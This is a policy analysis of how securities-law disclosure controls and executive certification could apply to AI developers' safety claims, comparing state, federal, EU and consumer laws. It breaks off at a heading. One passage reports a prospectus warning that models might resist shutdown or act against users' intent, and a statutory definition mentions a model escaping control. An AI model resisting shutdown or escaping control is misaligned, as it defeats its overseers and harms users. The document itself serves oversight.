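# Disclosure Controls and Executive Certification for AI Developers' Safety Claims

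## Safety claims and the securities controls proposed for them

Companies that build advanced AI models publish statements about how dangerous those models are and what they have done to make them safer. Governments, customers and investors act on these statements but mostly have to take the developer's word for them. Investors once had to trust company accounts in much the same way. Since 2002, United States securities law has required listed companies to maintain disclosure procedures, test them at set intervals, and publish certifications signed by the chief executive and chief financial officer. AI developers are now listing on stock exchanges, so whether these requirements would work for AI safety claims has become a practical question.

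### What developers publish

A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, contains the model's test results, known risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Some developers also issue risk reports, which assess the combined danger from their models and come out at intervals instead of with each release. Benchmark results, which are scores on a fixed set of test problems, appear in all of these documents and in launch announcements.

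A safety claim is a statement in any of these documents about a model's risks, its safeguards or the developer's compliance with its own framework. A capability claim is a statement about what the model can do, such as a benchmark score or a finding that the model falls short of a danger threshold. Developers often base a safety claim on a capability claim, arguing that their safeguards are sufficient because tests showed that the model could not do much harm.

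METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared AI developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write such a framework, and four joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. All twelve frameworks include measures against misuse of a released model, accountability arrangements, and terms for revising the framework. Nine set capability thresholds, eight name conditions under which the company would halt development, and seven include a commitment to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities.

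The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level for biology when it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. No test measures that directly, so OpenAI has to decide how well its tests represent what a novice could do in a real laboratory, and then whether the results meet the threshold. Microsoft's thresholds are explicitly qualitative, while xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores. One line in a system card can therefore summarize weeks of testing and several debatable decisions.

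*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, insurers, investors and policymakers among the outsiders who depend on developers' safety claims. The investors now include members of the public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserved up to 20 percent of the shares in its November 2026 initial public offering for retail buyers (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

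Readers of a developer's safety claims cannot check them for themselves. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a reader cannot tell whether the result holds more widely or whether the company softened or withheld a bad one. Some developers let outsiders examine non-public material, but under private contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some of this secrecy is legitimate because full details could expose trade secrets or weaken security. Even a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it.

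Their remedy is audit by independent experts with access to confidential material, under a supervisory body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. They define four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments or sell insurance based on them, so their remedy deserves more scrutiny than their diagnosis. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team inside the company, separate from senior management, that tells the board whether risk management works. He concedes that such a team adds friction, that management can capture it, and that its value depends on its members' ability to spot bad practice.

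Both kinds of auditor examine what a company does, whereas the securities controls start with a statement the company is about to publish and trace it back to the people who know whether it is true.

### The model from securities law

That model was a response to corporate fraud. Enron, an energy company, had hidden debts in entities that it kept off its balance sheet, and WorldCom, a telephone company, had booked ordinary running costs as investments. Their collapse, along with that of the cable operator Adelphia, cost investors billions of dollars and set off a public backlash, which EBSCO's reference article *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* treats as the origin of the reform. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002. The purpose given in its full title is "to protect investors by improving the accuracy and reliability of corporate disclosures".

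The first part of the system is disclosure controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed a requirement of this kind six weeks before the Act passed and adopted it in August 2002 as Exchange Act Rule 13a-15. The current text, eCFR's *Controls and procedures*, defines disclosure controls as the procedures a company designs so that the information it must put in its SEC reports is "recorded, processed, summarized and reported" on time. These include procedures for getting that information to management, particularly the chief executive and the chief financial officer, early enough for them to decide what to disclose. Management must evaluate the controls at the end of every fiscal quarter, with the participation of those two officers.

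The term "disclosure controls" was new. Accountants already used "internal controls" to mean controls over financial reporting and a company's assets, and Congress had used that phrase in the Act. But the SEC believed that Congress also wanted senior officers to vouch for material non-financial information, meaning information important enough that omitting or misstating it would mislead the reader. *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the SEC's release, therefore kept the old term and defined a wider one. It said that companies' procedures should capture information relevant to deciding whether they need to disclose developments and risks in their business, and that for some businesses this may mean assessing operational and regulatory risks. For a company that sells frontier models, the results of dangerous-capability tests are an obvious candidate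 for such information.

The SEC can also take enforcement action against a company that fails to maintain or review its procedures, even if nothing it published was wrong. This would be a demanding standard for AI developers, who would be in breach if nobody had checked a system card against the test records, even if the card turned out to be accurate.

The agency prescribed no particular procedures and expected each company to develop a process that suited its business. It did recommend a committee to consider whether information is material and to decide in good time what the company must disclose. It suggested that the controller, the general counsel, the chief risk officer, the head of investor relations, and people from the business units serve as members. A company does not break the rule merely by not having such a committee.

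Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer each to certify, for every quarterly and annual report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, that the financial information gives a fair picture, and that they are responsible for the disclosure controls and have evaluated them. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the financial controls and any fraud by people with a significant role in those controls. Section 906 requires a separate certification under federal criminal law. Section 404 covers only financial controls, which management must assess and report on each year. Under the rules in the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), the company's outside auditor attests to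 that assessment, though Congress has since exempted smaller companies from this requirement.

### Two sets of controls, and which one safety claims need

The section 404 test covers internal control over financial reporting, the narrower set of procedures that keeps a company's accounts reliable. Many commenters on the SEC's proposals said they could not distinguish it from disclosure controls, so the agency gave an example. Some companies require two signatures on a cheque. This requirement protects the company's money and can be part of its internal control over financial reporting, but the company may reasonably exclude it from its disclosure controls because it does little to get information into a report.

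A procedure can be a disclosure control without being an accounting control. For example, a manufacturer might require any engineer who finds a serious product defect to tell the lawyers drafting the quarterly report within two days. No ledger entry depends on that requirement, but the accuracy of the report may. Many procedures are both kinds of control, such as those that ensure staff record transactions properly.

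| | Disclosure controls | Internal control over financial reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Everything the company must put in its SEC reports, financial or not | The accounts, and the safeguarding of assets |
| Management's evaluation | Every quarter | Every year, with a quarterly review of material changes |
| Yardstick for the evaluation | None in the rule | A recognised control framework that its authors put out for public comment |
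| Outside auditor | No attestation under section 404 | Attests to management's assessment, except at smaller companies |

The controls in the lower half of the table cover non-financial information, which would include safety claims, but they have no set standard and no auditor. A developer could therefore adopt them quickly, without waiting for a standards body. It would also be open to the objection that Brundage and colleagues raise against companies "checking their own homework".

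Financial controls can be tested strictly because accountants broadly agree on what correct accounts look like and have a shared body of rules, generally accepted accounting principles, to test against. Developers have no standard as settled for dangerous-capability tests. Five of the frameworks in METR's comparison lack a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities, which suggests that such a standard is far off.

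A safety claim can be wrong because the test was poor, for example because the testers did not try hard enough to get the dangerous behaviour out of the model. It can also be wrong because the result of a good test never reached the person writing the system card, or reached them in a softened form. Disclosure controls are well suited to the second problem. They can establish that the card matches the test records, that the person who ran the test has seen the sentence describing it, and that there is a process for including late results. They do not improve the test itself, so a company with excellent disclosure controls could still faithfully report a wrong result.

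Still, the accounting practice of keeping documented evidence is worth adopting for safety claims. When management assesses financial controls, the SEC wrote, asking people whether the controls work is generally not enough; the company needs evidence, including documents, of how it designed and tested them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, makes a similar demand of federal AI legislation, arguing that oversight begins too late without records from the time of the events and truly independent verification.

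### Where the rule stops

Rule 13a-15 applies only to companies with registered securities, and only to information that they must include in reports under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It does not cover a privately held developer without registered securities, or a system card on a website, even a public company's. Securities law does not require companies to publish system cards, so the rule does not require management to evaluate the procedures behind one, and no officer has to certify it. This changes if a filing draws on the card, or if another law covers it, as California's Senate Bill 53 covers safety frameworks.

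The section 302 certificate covers quarterly and annual reports but not current reports, the short filings in which a company announces a major event between the regular ones. The SEC still requires disclosure controls to cover current reports. If a developer had to disclose a serious model failure in one, its controls should catch the event, but neither officer would have to certify the report.

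More developers now meet the first condition. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA have been listed for years. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on November 19, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A newly listed company must maintain disclosure controls from the start, but its duty to maintain and assess internal control over financial reporting begins only after it has filed an annual report.

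The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 ran to 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, the company warned that its models might resist shutdown or act against a user's intent, and that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also claimed to have strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes to block misuse, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

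These safety claims appear in a prospectus, which falls under the Securities Act of 1933. Rule 13a-15 was issued under a different statute and does not govern the prospectus directly. But Anthropic must now file quarterly and annual reports with the SEC. Where those reports must cover the same risks, the company needs disclosure controls for what it writes about them, and two officers must certify the reports.

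On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He made the promise in a company message, not a periodic report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic will not pace frontier development on its own, and that it will accept evaluators working inside the company but wants the whole industry to take any further steps together.

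The two positions may well be compatible, since holding back one's own model until it is safe differs from slowing a whole field. Still, an investor who had read only one would form a different idea of how much delay the company would accept than an investor who had read only the other. Rule 13a-15 does not require anyone at Anthropic to compare the two positions before the message goes out, but a disclosure committee with authority over safety claims would be responsible for doing so.

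Extending the controls voluntarily or by a new law would formally close that gap. Whether it would make the claims more reliable depends on three questions. The first is whether a developer can build controls that work for safety claims when the tests behind them lack an agreed standard. The second is whether a senior officer can honestly sign for a statement such as "this model does not reach the threshold" when the evidence is imperfect tests and someone's judgement of them. The third is whether the controls reach third parties, such as the outside evaluators whose findings a system card cites or the suppliers whose computers run the models. Anthropic, for example, depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and its chief executive has no authority over them.

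## Working out which laws govern a published claim

Suppose a system card contains this sentence: "Our tests indicate that the model does not reach the biological threshold in our safety framework, and we have applied the safeguards that the framework requires." The first half is about the model, and the second is about the company's compliance with its own policy. The laws that govern each half depend on the developer's computing power and revenue, where people can use the model, and whether investors have bought the developer's securities.

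A team that sets up controls needs to determine early which laws govern a claim, because the laws differ on which statements they cover, whether an honest mistake is a violation, and who must check the claim. Illinois will require an outside audit, and most of the other laws require at least a description of internal governance. None of the AI laws discussed here requires an officer of the developer to sign a system card.

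### California: SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. xAI therefore counts as large through its owner, SpaceX, whatever its own sales.

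A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

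Under the statute, each company chooses its own thresholds, and failing to comply with its own framework is a violation. The second half of the example sentence therefore carries two legal risks. If the company skipped a safeguard that its framework requires, it has both broken the framework and made a false statement about it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the requirement. So only a large developer must publish something like the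 first half of the sentence.

A frontier developer of either size that does make the claim is subject to the ban on false statements, which prohibits "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The wording of the codified version, in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, does not limit the ban to the transparency report, so it also covers a launch post, a sales presentation or an interview with the chief executive. Controls limited to the system card would therefore miss much of what the law covers.

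The subject matter is narrower. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The biological claim in the example fits this definition. A coding benchmark score usually would not, nor would a statement about bias, privacy or everyday reliability, even if it appeared on the same page.

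The ban does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". If a developer tests a model carefully and finds it below the threshold, and outsiders later draw out the dangerous capability with a better technique, the published claim was wrong but the company has probably not broken the law. The outcome is harder to predict when one of the company's own teams had a contrary result that the person drafting the card never saw. The drafter acted in good faith, but a court might find it unreasonable for a company to publish such a claim without asking the people who ran the tests.

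Disclosure controls are designed to prevent that failure. SB 53 does not require them, but it gives developers a strong reason to have them, because dated test records and a documented review are the obvious way to show that a statement was reasonable.

Lawmakers weakened the ban before the bill passed. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the good-faith exception and a reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million among the changes. Under the final law, penalties depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, the cap is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For the largest developers, it is trivial unless the Attorney General can count many violations.

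The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the rule but faces no penalty under that clause.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, especially in interviews and posts where they aren't required to discuss it. That seems right for voluntary statements, although the good-faith exception makes speaking less risky. Large developers must discuss catastrophic risk in the transparency report, but the law sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries, so a cautious lawyer could cut the example sentence down to something true but nearly useless.

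SB 53 requires neither an audit nor an officer's certificate. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the company decides what they are. The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties, though the statute does not plainly require the company to use any.

The whistleblower provisions contain the nearest thing to a disclosure control. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. At least once a quarter, it must share their reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Like Rule 13a-15, this brings information to senior management, but the channel carries complaints, so a worrying test result reaches the board this way only if someone files a complaint about it.

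Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company may therefore describe the same model publicly in its system card and confidentially in a summary to the state, and somebody should compare the two documents before either goes out.

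### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled closely on California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that it applies to developers that make their models available in New York, so a company with offices elsewhere can still be covered.

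The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law in substance on the thresholds, the transparency report, the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalty clause covers only large developers, and private parties cannot sue under the Act.

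New York also requires large developers to register. They must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, or sooner if something material changes. The statement identifies the company's main owners and names three contacts, who receive the government's inquiries but do not vouch for anything the company has published.

The office can also make rules, and the RAISE Act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements. The same department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to file a yearly statement on their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer. The Act does not provide for a similar certificate, and it is unclear whether the rule-making power would allow one. Still, the department's experience makes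 it a plausible place for officer certification of safety claims to start.

### Illinois: an audit that includes published statements

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed Senate Bill 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Its penalties match New York's, and only the Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

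The definitions, the transparency report and the ban on false statements again follow California law. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The main addition is an annual audit, for which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to retain an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, and to give that auditor access to unredacted material. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

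The auditor examines compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which include the ban on false and misleading statements as well as the duties to publish and follow a framework. Read literally, this wording requires the auditor to assess whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk were materially false, so the audit would cover the example sentence.

The Act is less clear about how thorough the auditor must be. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed the standards known by that name to audit financial statements. An auditor could satisfy a loose reading by checking the sentence against the company's test records, while a stricter reading might require the auditor to assess the quality of the tests.

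The auditor's report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the company has designated senior people to implement the requirements and given them enough authority. This is the closest any of the state laws comes to section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But Illinois doesn't require the management assessment that section 404 requires before the auditor attests. Illinois requires only the lead auditor to sign the report, so a chief executive could complete the process without signing anything about the controls.

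The obligation to publish and follow a framework also begins in Illinois on January 1, 2028. Given that date and the audit date, an Illinois auditor will probably never review a system card published in late 2026, but may review one for a model released in 2028.

### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union regulates the same developers through its AI Act, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign but still has to comply with the Act.

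A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report on the risk assessment and the safeguards. The public sees summaries at most. A claim like the example sentence would therefore matter mainly in the confidential report rather than in the system card. The penalties are much heavier than the American ones. Under the AI Act, a provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million.

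The code is also more specific about governance than the state laws. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for oversight, risk management, monitoring and assurance, including to members of the company's management body. It generally expects independent outside evaluation of a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. This evaluation does not audit how the company prepares its statements, and the code has no counterpart to the section 302 certificate.

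In the United States, the federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

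The accord can still have indirect legal effects. If a company falsely tells the public that it complies with the accord, consumer or securities law may apply to that claim as it would to any other. A register of safety claims should therefore include claims of compliance with the accord.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would turn several of these duties into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan and four others, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

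The federal bill sorts developers into tiers mainly by what they spend. A developer counts as large if, over the past 36 months, it had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could therefore fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold and still count as large under the federal bill.

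The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrower than the state laws on published statements. A developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or convey a false impression, but the ban covers only the transparency report and the subjects that report must address. The example sentence would fall under the ban if the card served as the transparency report, but not if it appeared in a launch post or an interview. An enforcer would also have to prove that the developer knew the statement was inaccurate, whereas California leaves room to pursue a company that was merely careless. The bill is broader in one respect, because the inaccuracy does not have to be material.

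A large developer would need an annual audit on much the same terms as in Illinois, with an assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. But this audit concerns compliance with the company's own framework, so it would test the second half of the example sentence, on safeguards, more directly than the first. It would cover whether the model falls below the threshold only to the extent that the framework says how to decide that.

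As a second, more demanding check, very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. It would assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would report at least every six months, and each report would have to identify any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness".

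The phrase "material weakness" comes from financial auditing, where it means a control failure that leaves a reasonable possibility of an important misstatement going uncaught. The bill does not define the phrase, but in context it refers to a weakness in reducing catastrophic risk, so a company could have a material weakness in this sense while describing its models accurately. Readers who know the term from securities law could easily misread a report of such a weakness.

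The verification report carries a certificate much like the one that section 302 requires. The person responsible, who works for the verifier, must certify that the report is accurate and omits no material information, that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the rules. The developer must then file its own response with the Commerce Department. A material misrepresentation in that response is punishable, but the provisions on transparency, audit and verification do not require any officer of the developer to sign it.

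The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues would count separately. If a court accepted that a false transparency report on a website is a continuing violation, the maximum after thirty days would be $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary says this clause is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place. If the states' bans on false statements count as transparency obligations, the bill would replace a broad rule on developers' statements with a narrow one, in exchange for more outside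 scrutiny of their conduct.

### Securities law, listed or not

Securities law treats the same sentence differently depending on where it appears. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are listed, so they must file certified annual and quarterly reports. OpenAI is private and files none.

The date of Anthropic's first certified report after its November listing depends on the period covered by the accounts in its prospectus. A newly listed company must file a quarterly report for the first quarter after the latest accounts in its prospectus. The report is due 45 days after the company's SEC registration takes effect or on the usual deadline, whichever is later. If Anthropic's accounts ran to June 2026, its first certified report is due in early January 2027. If they ran to September and its financial year is the calendar year, the first will be the annual report, due by the end of March. Any safety claims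 in that first certified report will be Anthropic's first to be covered by an officer's certificate.

Executive certification covers only a company's periodic reports to the SEC, but Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, covers statements in any medium. It prohibits anyone from making an untrue statement of a material fact, or leaving out one needed to keep a statement from misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The rule also applies to private companies, so OpenAI risks liability when it raises money from investors who rely on what it has published.

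Under SEC Rule 10b-5, a plaintiff or the SEC must show that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. Honest errors and silence are not fraud under the rule, but a half-truth can be, such as reporting one reassuring biological test and leaving out a worrying one. Statements in a prospectus are riskier for the issuer, because investors who bought the shares can sue over a material falsehood without proving intent.

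The closest precedent for a system card comes from a cybersecurity case against SolarWinds, which sells network management software to large organisations. In December 2020 it became public that hackers had inserted malicious code into one of its products. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown. A central part of the case was a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described its password rules, its limits on who could reach sensitive systems, and its use of a recognised security framework. According to the SEC, internal assessments and messages showed that the company's practice was much worse than the statement described.

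SolarWinds wrote the statement for customers and did not file it with the SEC. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, still allowed the fraud claim based on it to go ahead, because investors could also read the website and the SEC had plausibly alleged that the passages on passwords and access were materially misleading. He dismissed the claims about press releases and blog posts that praised the company's security in general terms, because reasonable investors do not rely on such praise.

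The judge also dismissed both claims about controls, for reasons that bear directly on AI developers. The SEC argued that weak cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls, but he held that the statute's phrase refers to financial accounting. The SEC also argued that the company's disclosure controls were deficient because staff underrated two earlier incidents and so did not report them to senior managers. He found that the company had a system for escalating incidents, and that mistakes in using it did not show that the system was inadequate.

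The remaining fraud claim never reached trial. In November 2025 the SEC, the company and Brown jointly asked the court to dismiss the case for good. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The July 2024 ruling therefore shows only what one district judge thought was enough to let a claim proceed, and it does not bind other courts.

Even so, the example sentence resembles the SolarWinds statement more than the blog posts. It is specific, somebody can check it against internal records, and customers are meant to rely on it. A general statement such as "We take biological risk very seriously" would probably be safe. This gives companies an incentive to be vague, because the precise claims that help readers most are also the most likely to support a lawsuit. The ruling on disclosure controls, by contrast, suggests that a developer with a sensible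 escalation procedure will not breach the controls rule each time one result fails to reach the right person, although a pattern of such failures would be harder to defend.

### Consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, whether or not the company is listed. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent, so the Act is the strictest of the American rules for a developer that was honestly mistaken, at least where customers relied on the claim in deciding to use the model.

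The FTC's remedies for a first offence are weak. It usually obtains an order against future deception, and civil penalties come mainly if the company breaks that order. These orders commonly last 20 years and can require a company to set up compliance procedures, so the FTC could impose something like disclosure controls on one developer at a time. In September 2026 an official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had been under way for weeks.

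The laws differ most when a company publishes a false claim without lying. The example sentence might be false because one team had a contrary test result that never reached the drafter. The FTC could act if the sentence was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. California's Attorney General could act if the company's failure to find the result was unreasonable. The SEC would have to prove under Rule 10b-5 that someone knew of the result or recklessly ignored it, and an enforcer under the FRONTIER Act would have to prove that the developer knew the sentence was inaccurate. Good disclosure controls make this kind of error less likely, which reduces the company's risk under all four laws. They also record who saw the result, which helps or hurts the company depending on whether it acted properly.

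| Regime | Status | Published statements covered | Internal governance | Outside audit | Developer officer's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Statements on catastrophic risk; for large developers, also on their frameworks | Framework must describe it; staff concerns go to officers and directors each quarter | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Framework must describe it in detail; three named contacts | No | No |
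| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Same as California | Framework must describe it; auditor assesses controls | Yes, annual | No; the lead auditor signs |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Mainly confidential reports to the AI Office | Responsibilities assigned, including within the management body | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | No |
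| White House accord | Voluntary | None by law | Internal controls and a board committee | External auditor | None by law |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Knowing inaccuracies in transparency reports | Framework must describe it; auditor assesses controls | Yes, annual; very large developers also need a licensed verifier | No; the auditor and the verifier sign |
| Exchange Act reporting rules | In force for listed companies | SEC reports | Disclosure controls, evaluated quarterly | Financial controls only, with exemptions | Yes, chief executive and chief financial officer |
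| Rule 10b-5 | In force, listed or private | Any material statement connected with buying or selling securities | No | No | No |
| FTC Act | In force, listed or private | Any material claim likely to mislead consumers | Only if an order imposes it | Only if an order imposes it | Only if an order imposes it |

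## Listing the claims and deciding which ones matter

The example sentence about the biological threshold contains three claims: the company ran tests that gave certain results, it judged that those results put the model below the threshold, and it applied the safeguards its framework requires. Different people know whether each claim is true. The testers have the scores, a manager or committee compared them with the threshold, and engineers know which safeguards are running. If one person signs off on the whole sentence, they can miss an error in any of these claims.

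Anyone setting up controls should therefore split the system card into statements that can each be true or false on their own, and list them in a claims register. The register should include claims in captions, charts and footnotes, and also those in launch posts, because California's ban on false statements covers launch posts too. Some claims are only implied. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), a guide on the researcher's own website, gives the example of a table of scores from which readers may infer that the company has a risk under control. Readers may act on that inference, so the register should include it.

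### Six types of claim

Most statements in a system card fall into one of six types. The last column of the table lists what a reviewer should look for.

| Type | Example | Evidence that would support it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | "The model refused 92 percent of harmful requests" | The requests, the scoring rules, the exact model version and the raw results | A wrong number, a different model version, or a scoring rule that readers would not expect |
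| Threshold finding | "The model does not reach the biological threshold" | Test results, a pass mark set in advance, and reasons to think the tests reflect real-world danger | The model has the capability and the tests missed it |
| Adequacy of a safeguard | "Our filters reduce misuse to an acceptable level" | Results from people who tried hard to defeat the filters, and a definition of "acceptable" | Attackers get through more often than the definition allows |
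| Compliance with the framework | "We completed every assessment our framework requires" | Dated records of each assessment | Staff skipped an assessment or did it after release |
| Promise about the future | "We will retest the model every six months" | A plan, a budget and a responsible person at the time of publication | The company did not intend to do it, or knew it could not |
| Opinion | "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks" | A record of who held the view and what they had looked at | Nobody responsible held the view, or it lacked the basis that readers would assume |

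A claim's type depends on what would make it false, not on how it is worded. Adding "we believe" to a refusal rate does not turn it into an opinion, because anyone with the records can still check the number. For a promise, a reviewer can check before publication whether the company has the means to keep it, but only later events show whether it did. A company that sincerely promises to retest and then fails to do so has still broken its promise.

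Threshold findings include the developer's judgement of how well its tests represent the real danger, though they look like measurements. The register should record that judgement separately from the scores and name the person who made it.

### One measurement and three headlines

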